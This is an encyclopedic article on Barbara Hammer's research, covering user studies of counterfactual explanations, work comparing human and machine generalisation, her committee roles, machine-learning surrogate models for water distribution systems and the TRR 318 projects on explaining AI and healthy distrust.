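ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x),

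where h is the model, x the original input and y′ the desired output. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output and the second a penalty for moving away from the original input. The number C sets the balance between them.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) pointed out in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* that only about one in three papers on these explanations included a test with users. Many researchers had assumed that people would find the explanations helpful, because people often think about what might have been. Kuhl and her colleagues designed an online game for such tests, with a subject on which everyone is a beginner.

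The player looks after 20 aliens and feeds them twelve times. Each meal has up to six leaves from each of five plants, which allows 16,807 combinations. A decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, then adds or removes up to ten aliens, but the pack never shrinks below two. After every second meal, all players see a summary of their last two choices. The test group also sees, for each choice, a similar meal that would have worked better.

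Kuhl and colleagues ran two experiments in March 2022, each with 45 paid online workers. They excluded people who had not paid attention or had kept repeating the same answers, which left 39 players in the first experiment and 43 in the second. In the first experiment, choosing more leaves of plant 2 helped, up to five leaves, but only in combination with one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. For the second experiment, they removed the plant 5 condition.

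With the harder rule, players who saw counterfactuals built up their packs, while every player without them finished with the minimum of two aliens. With the easier rule, some players without counterfactuals also improved, but those who saw them were significantly ahead from the fifth meal on. All the players who saw counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57 per cent of those who didn't.

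However, players can copy the better meal shown in a counterfactual without understanding why it is better, so a bigger pack is weak evidence of understanding. In the survey after the game, among players given the harder rule, those who had seen counterfactuals were better at saying which plants mattered, averaging 3.0 correct judgements out of five against 1.9 for the other group. With the easier rule, the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

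Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. They had run this experiment a few months earlier, in November 2021. One group saw the closest meal that would have worked better. The other saw only "plausible" meals, those in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible meals to help more because they would give players a more accurate picture of the data.

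Instead, the players who saw the closest meals did better. Kuhl and colleagues analysed 74 of their 100 recruits and found significant differences between the groups in the last two rounds, but not over the game as a whole, so the evidence is modest. Players found both kinds of explanation about equally helpful, so a survey alone would have missed the effect. The researchers suggested that newcomers to an alien world have no sense of what is plausible there, and that small changes are easier to compare with one's own choice. The result may not carry over to loans or medicine, where people know what is realistic.

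A third study, *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023), tested whether people learn more from seeing how they could have done better or how they could have done worse. The 161 players saw better meals, worse meals, one of each, or no counterfactuals. Better meals helped most, and a mixture helped more than worse meals alone or no counterfactuals. Kuhl and colleagues thought better meals might have helped most because they matched the players' goal of improving. Copying could also explain part of the advantage, since players gain nothing by copying a worse meal. But the players who saw better meals also knew more about which plants mattered, which copying alone would not explain.

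The ranking may differ for other tasks. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people decided whether they would drive after drinking or handle an unknown chemical. Their decisions matched the model's predictions better after explanations that pointed to a worse outcome.

### Do machines generalise like people?

The Alien Zoo studies used small decision trees, and SAM-kNN stores at most a few thousand cases, whereas the best-known AI systems are now large models that developers train on enormous amounts of data and then adapt. Hammer's recent public statements are mostly about how such systems compare with people. Her group is still active, with three papers at the neural-network conference ICANN in September 2026.

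In May 2024 she co-organised a workshop for computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for informatics. The workshop led to a perspective, an article that argues a position without reporting new experiments. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on 15 September 2025. Its 25 authors include Michael Biehl and Thomas Villmann, who had worked with Hammer for about twenty years. The research was part of the joint project SAIL.

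*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) divides AI methods into three families. Statistical methods, which include large language models, extract patterns from many examples. Knowledge-informed methods use explicit rules or theories, which people can inspect but must first be able to write down. Instance-based methods, such as SAM-kNN, compare each new case with stored ones. The paper gives each family a plus or a minus on ten abilities. Statistical methods get a plus for accuracy and for handling complex data, but a minus for learning from a few samples, for coping with noise and shifted inputs, and for "explicit knowledge manipulation". The paper recommends research on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which Hammer had already called for in 2004.

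Drift is a problem for large models too. When developers keep adapting a model to new data, it can lose earlier abilities, and Ilievski and colleagues noted that this forgetting seems worse in larger language models. One remedy they discussed is to build stored examples into the model, an idea related to SAM-kNN's long-term memory. Hammer also co-wrote *Don't drift away*, a 2025 overview of learning from streams, which Ilievski and colleagues cite for its benchmarks.

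Hammer explained the comparison with people in an interview on 15 July 2026, Welt der Physik's *KI lernt anders als Menschen* ("AI learns differently from people"). In her example, a model has learned to predict the orbits of Mars and Saturn. If it can also predict the Earth's orbit, it has generalised, and one can then ask whether it has learned Kepler's laws. She also described two differences between people and AI. Someone who puts on sunglasses still recognises what is in a picture, but an image-recognition program would at first do worse on darkened pictures. A person who has seen a fruit once can recognise it the next time, while common AI methods need very large amounts of data.

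Ilievski and colleagues reported that no general guarantees exist for data that differ from the training data. Developers can prepare a model for darker images by adding darkened pictures to the training set, but they cannot prepare it for changes that nobody foresees. Outsiders also have difficulty measuring how well large models handle unfamiliar data, because they seldom know what was in the training data. The article cites a finding by Li and Flanigan that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones, which suggests that some of the earlier tests were in its training data.

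The article gives instance-based methods a plus for coping with shifts, but coping can mean different things. SAM-kNN recovers once it has received enough correctly labelled cases from the new situation, whereas a person wearing sunglasses adjusts without any.

The fruit example holds best for a model trained from scratch. Ilievski and colleagues wrote that language models can learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, and that people learn quickly because they draw on a lifetime of experience. A fair comparison should count both the model's earlier training and the person's earlier experience. People would probably still need far less data in total, but a trained model may need only a few examples of something new.

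Hammer also claimed more broadly in the interview that AI models are very limited in transferring what they have learned to similar tasks. Recent results in mathematics count against this. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers must grow with their size, and OpenAI formalised it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with a Lean proof of the main result.

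These problems were open, so the models could not have copied the solutions from their training data. Ilievski and colleagues listed theorem proving as a test of explicit knowledge manipulation, and the minus they gave statistical methods no longer fits the best systems. Even in a system that uses proof-checking software, the model still has to find the proof, which weakens the objection that such a system is a hybrid. But we can learn little from these proofs about how well a vision system works in darkness, or how much data a model needs to learn something new.

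Machines can therefore generalise differently from people even where they do better. Hammer considers this difference important for the use of AI in medicine, transport and decision-making. In *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*, the university's report on the article, she told Nienhaus that people need to understand how the systems deal with the unknown. Ilievski and colleagues connected the question with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's preferences. A system might respect those preferences in every tested situation and still violate them in a new one, because it has drawn a different general rule from the same examples.

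Ilievski and colleagues argued that for everyday cooperation, it is enough if a system's results fit human concepts, even if the system reaches them in another way. But when the two sides disagree, for example when a doctor and an AI system diagnose different types of tumour, the doctor needs to know the system's reasons, in terms both can use, to find out which of them is wrong.

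## Leading joint projects and serving on scientific committees

Hammer has also spent more than a decade on committees that shape what other researchers can do. Most of her early posts were at IEEE CIS, the engineers' society for neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation. Each of its technical committees covers one subject, mainly by organising conference sessions and setting up task forces on new topics. The distinguished lecturers committee chooses experts whom local chapters can invite to speak. None of these committees funds research projects. The administrative committee governs the whole society, as the board does at the International Neural Network Society (INNS). The neural networks group of the German Informatics Society (GI) brings together specialists in Germany.

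Her later posts affect other people's work more directly. The scientific directorate of Schloss Dagstuhl decides which proposed seminars take place, and the Humboldt Foundation's selection committee decides which researchers from abroad receive a fellowship to work in Germany. At the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of basic research, outside experts first assess each application. The subject's review board, elected by researchers, then checks the assessments, compares the applications and recommends which to fund. Another DFG committee makes the final decision. Academia Europaea, by contrast, elects members in recognition of their research, and membership carries no power over funding.

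Academia Europaea has the fullest list of her terms:

| Body | Position | Term |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE CIS, data mining and big data committee | Chair | 2013–2014 |
| GI, neural networks group | Chair | Elected 2013 |
| IEEE CIS, distinguished lecturers committee | Chair | 2016–2017 |
| IEEE CIS, administrative committee | Member | 2016–2019 |
| INNS board | Member | 2017–2019 |
| IEEE CIS, neural networks committee | Chair | 2019–2020 |
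| Schloss Dagstuhl, scientific directorate | Member | 2019–2024 |
| Humboldt Foundation, selection committee | Member | Appointed 2023 |
| DFG, review board for machine learning | Member | 2024–2027 |
| Academia Europaea | Member | Elected 2024 |

The DFG term is still running. In July 2026, the Lamarr Institute's profile also listed her as a member of the Humboldt committee, where she represents computer science. The profile also listed her as a member of the Dagstuhl directorate, but that is probably out of date, since her term ended in 2024. According to a 2022 biography from KIOS CoE, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, she was an associate editor of three IEEE journals.

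### Water-Futures

Hammer is one of four principal investigators of Water-Futures, a project on how cities should plan and run their drinking water systems. She is responsible for machine learning. Marios Polycarpou, the director of KIOS, works on control theory, Dragan Savić of the Dutch institute KWR on water research, and Phoebe Koundouri of Athens University of Economics and Business on socio-economics.

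The European Research Council (ERC) awarded them a Synergy Grant, which funds projects that only a group of researchers can carry out. According to Bielefeld University's *European Funding Worth Millions for Bielefeld Computer Scientist*, the grant is worth €10 million over six years, including €2.4 million for Bielefeld, and 8 per cent of applications in that round succeeded. Work began in mid-2021 and will continue until 2027.

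Water companies have to notice leaks within hours, but they also have to choose pipes that will last for decades in a climate nobody can predict exactly. Hammer told Bielefeld University that people such as engineers and politicians make the final decisions, so the technology has to provide explanations for its results. If a program detects that a neighbourhood has no water, for example, it might identify a rusty pipe or low pressure elsewhere as the cause. It could also give a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the problem to disappear.

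### Calculating pressure and flow

Engineers can't experiment freely on a city's water supply, so they test their plans in a simulator, often EPANET. Adding even a few pipes can require many simulations. In *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems* (2024), Inaam Ashraf, Janine Strotherm, Luca Hermes and Hammer, all in Bielefeld, presented a faster substitute for the simulator.

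Their model takes as input the layout of the pipes, the resistance of each pipe, the demand of every consumer and the head at each reservoir. The head is a measure of the water's energy, equal to its pressure plus its elevation. The model then calculates the head at every junction and the flow through every pipe.

Two laws determine the answer. At every junction, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing out plus whatever consumers take there. And for a pipe between junctions v and u,

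h_v − h_u = r · sgn(q) · |q|^1.852,

where h is the head, q the flow from v to u, sgn(q) its direction (+1 or −1), and r the pipe's resistance, which depends on its length, diameter and roughness. Water therefore flows from the higher head to the lower. Doubling the flow multiplies the loss of head by about 3.6, and halving the diameter multiplies it by about 29.

The first law alone usually leaves many possible answers. Suppose two pipes lead from a reservoir to a consumer who needs 10 litres per second. The pipes could meet this demand by carrying 5 litres each, or 8 and 2. But both pipes connect the same two points, so the loss of head must be the same in both. If the pipes are identical, each must carry 5 litres. A split of 8 and 2 is possible only if the second pipe has about 13 times the resistance of the first.

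The model has a trained part and a fixed part. The trained part is a graph neural network that repeatedly combines the numbers at each junction with those at neighbouring junctions, then uses the results to estimate the flow in every pipe. The folding networks in Hammer's thesis worked in a similar way on trees, which, unlike a water system, have no loops.

The fixed part applies the second law. It starts from the known heads at the reservoirs and works outward, subtracting the loss that the estimated flow would cause in each pipe. It then recalculates all the flows and demands from the resulting heads. Ashraf and colleagues proved that this step leaves correct flows unchanged, apart from a tiny constant added for numerical reasons.

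Both sets of flows then go back into the trained part, and the cycle repeats 10 to 15 times during training. This repetition is needed for information to cross the whole system. One pass through the network's five layers carries information at most five pipes away, but ten cycles carry it up to fifty. The widest system in the tests is 24 pipes across.

Training requires no examples of correct heads or flows. The program adjusts the weights to reduce three gaps. The most important is between the consumers' actual demands and the demands that the estimated flows would satisfy. The other two, each with a tenth of the weight, are the same gap for the recalculated flows and the gap between the estimated and recalculated flows.

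Ashraf and colleagues tested the model on five water systems, using 30 unseen 14-day scenarios for each. The table gives average errors and the total computing time for all scenarios.

| System | Junctions | Error in demands | Difference from EPANET in flows | EPANET's time | Model's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 32 | 0.18% | 0.30% | 23 s | 6 s |
| Fossolo | 37 | 0.32% | 3.97% | 720 s | 7 s |
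| Pescara | 71 | 2.14% | 4.66% | 1,319 s | 10 s |
| L-Town, Area C | 93 | 1.00% | 0.34% | 1,380 s | 11 s |
| Zhi Jiang | 114 | 0.42% | 0.86% | 275 s | 16 s |

The heads differed from EPANET's by no more than 0.015 per cent on average. This looks better than the result for flows partly because heads are large numbers, but the differences were also small in absolute terms. In Area C, where the reservoir has a head of 200 metres, the average difference was about a centimetre. The flow errors came mostly from a few small flows that the model estimated badly, with little effect on heads or demands.

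The model was between 4 and 126 times as fast as EPANET. The size of the water system alone cannot explain this range, since EPANET took 31 times as long for Fossolo as for Hanoi, which has almost as many junctions. The model ran on a powerful graphics card, while the researchers called EPANET through a Python library, so part of the advantage may come from the set-up. The times also exclude training, which has to be done separately for each water system. The model therefore saves time when engineers want to test many variants of one system.

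The variants also have to stay fairly close to the training data. Ashraf and colleagues reported good results when demand changed by roughly 30 per cent and pipe diameter by up to 10 per cent. More importantly, the test systems had only reservoirs, consumers and pipes, while real ones also have pumps, valves and tanks. The model also assumes that every consumer gets the full amount of water, so it cannot show who would run short when pressure drops. Ashraf and colleagues listed removing most of these restrictions as future work, and *Scalable and Robust Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems* (2025) returned to the problem a year later.

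### What the water project has produced

Besides algorithms, the grant application promised an open-source toolbox, according to *Sustainable and equitable water infrastructures for the future*, an entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS. The team would apply its results to three kinds of water system: a mature and stable one, a mature one that is growing fast, and a young one with heavy losses and an intermittent supply in a developing country.

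*EPyT-Flow* (Artelt, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2024) presents a free toolkit that generates realistic data from simulated water networks, including data on water quality. Hammer and Polycarpou are among its six authors. Such data are useful because researchers need many examples of leaks and contamination to test a detection method, and utilities cannot produce them on purpose.

*Smart Water Futures*, the team's CORDIS report on the period up to July 2024, also lists a competition for leak detection methods, a way of designing water systems with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and ActiSiamese, an algorithm for detecting faults. Tools to help utilities prevent problems were still expected by the end of the project.

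In May 2026 KIOS organised a conference in Paphos as part of Water-Futures, with 250 participants from 30 countries, according to KIOS CoE's *KIOS eNews* (2026). The programme included a competition that *The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025) had set out. Teams planned a national water system in stages without knowing how the climate, the economy or public expectations would develop. They had to keep the system reliable and affordable while limiting debt and emissions. One early lesson, according to KWR's *Picking our battles*, was that being able to change a plan may matter more than an accurate forecast.

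All of this is useful to researchers, and some of it could soon be useful to utilities. A separate project, WaterSAFE, is using the results to build a system that warns of contaminated water. KIOS CoE planned to try the system on a small test installation and in controlled experiments in Limassol. These plans don't show that Water-Futures has reduced a city's water losses or spending, and neither does the size of the grant.

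### Explaining change

Hammer's other large collaboration is TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", a research centre of Paderborn and Bielefeld universities that the DFG has funded since July 2021. Its main finding so far is that an explanation works only if it takes account of the person receiving it, so even a perfect monologue can fail when a dialogue would work. In November 2025 the DFG extended the centre's funding to cover January 2026 to June 2029. Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence* puts the amount at about €14 million, for more than 60 researchers in 20 subprojects.

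Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn leads the centre, with Philipp Cimiano of Bielefeld as her deputy. Hammer is a principal investigator in two subprojects, so only part of the €14 million funds her work. She is not in the management team listed in TRR 318's *Developing Explanations Together*.

She and Eyke Hüllermeier lead one of them, C03, which deals with explaining how models change. The incremental method for measuring feature importance came from this subproject. TRR 318's *Project C03* lists its later work, much of which concerns Shapley values. These divide a model's output among the features by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes.

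Sometimes features matter only together. Suppose a model adds 10 points to a risk score if a patient takes two particular drugs, and nothing if the patient takes only one. Shapley values give each drug 5 points, which wrongly suggests that either is risky alone. Shapley interactions can give all 10 points to the pair, but calculating them can take a lot of computation because 20 features can form more than a million combinations. Fumagalli, Muschalik, Hüllermeier, Hammer and others developed faster exact methods for certain models and approximations for the rest, and released the software package shapiq in 2024.

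In the current phase, C03 is moving to AI systems made of several components. It also aims to plan explanations in advance instead of adding them afterwards.

### When distrust is healthy

The other subproject, C01, examines when people should doubt an AI system. Hammer has led it since 2021 with Ingrid Scharlau, a psychologist at Paderborn, and Benjamin Paaßen joined them as a project head in January 2026, according to the DFG's *Explanations for healthy distrust in large language models (C01)*.

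*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) argued that increasing people's trust in AI, as developers often hope explanations will do, is only sometimes an improvement. More trust helps against disuse, in which people ignore correct advice, but it can worsen overtrust, in which they follow wrong advice. To avoid overtrust, people need to recognise reasons not to rely on the system.

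For example, suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 80. A doctor who always follows the system makes 10 mistakes. One who corrects six of its errors but wrongly overrules it in two other cases makes only six. If the same doctor wrongly overruled it in ten cases, the total would rise to 14, so distrusting the system helps only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce.

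Peters and Visser argued that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. For example, a doctor may trust a system with the kind of scan it was trained on and distrust it with any other. On a single scale from distrust to trust, this doctor would fall somewhere in the middle, which describes neither attitude.

There can also be good reasons to distrust a system that makes no mistakes. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Suzana Alpsancar, Tobias Matzner and Scharlau (2025) gave the example of a health insurer that uses AI to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises premiums for those at higher risk. Independent agencies may have certified the system, but the insurer still profits from overestimating the risks, so customers have reason to be careful. Better engineering would not remove this reason, because it comes from how the insurer uses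 the system. The authors call this justified caution "healthy distrust".

Hammer co-authored *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experiments. It concluded that researchers still need better definitions of trust and distrust and better ways to measure them.

Healthy distrust has proved hard to produce. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with simulated AI advice that got worse during the experiment, and told some of them to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* states in its summary of the first phase that C01 "demonstrated that distrust is not easily fostered". Healthy distrust is also hard to measure. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau tried using visual attention as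 a sign of distrust, but the difficulty of the images had the opposite effect on attention to the one the researchers had expected.

C01 now focuses on people who use large language models for academic writing. The researchers plan to test "perplexing explanations", which are meant to make users stop and think. Explanations may not always deserve trust, and Hammer gave a lecture in Dortmund in December 2025 on when they do. RC Trust's *Trustworthy AI explanations unveiled* (2025) announced the lecture.

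### Training, transfer and a fellowship

Hammer heads Data-NInJA, a graduate school for doctoral researchers across North Rhine-Westphalia that works on trustworthy AI. It is funded by the state's science ministry, which also supported the work on the water model. Bielefeld University's *Current Research Projects* lists two Data-NInJA subprojects in her group, both from 2021 to 2025. One was on predicting how business processes would continue, and the other was on adapting sensors in shoe insoles and arm supports to individual users.

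The same ministry funds SAIL (2022–2026), the joint project behind the article on generalisation in humans and machines. SAIL studies the whole life of an AI system, including its running costs and long-term effects on users. In the more practical KI-Akademie OWL (2024–2028), four universities in the region offer courses and AI applications to companies, teachers and the public, with money from the federal research ministry. Hammer appears in the project list as a participant in both, alongside members of her group.

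In April 2023 she received the first fellowship of the Lamarr Institute, worth up to €600,000, for research on trustworthy AI for spatial data (Bielefeld University, *New AI Fellowship goes to computer scientist Barbara Hammer*). The research is meant to help with climate change and drinking water supply, so it overlaps with Water-Futures. The fellowship network also supported her colleague André Artelt's work on the 2026 water competition. Sources differ on when the fellowship ends. Her group's project list marks it as completed and dates it 2023–2025, while Academia Europaea gives 2023–2027 and the Lamarr Institute still called her a fellow in July 2026. The earlier end date may refer only to the funded project and the later one to the title.
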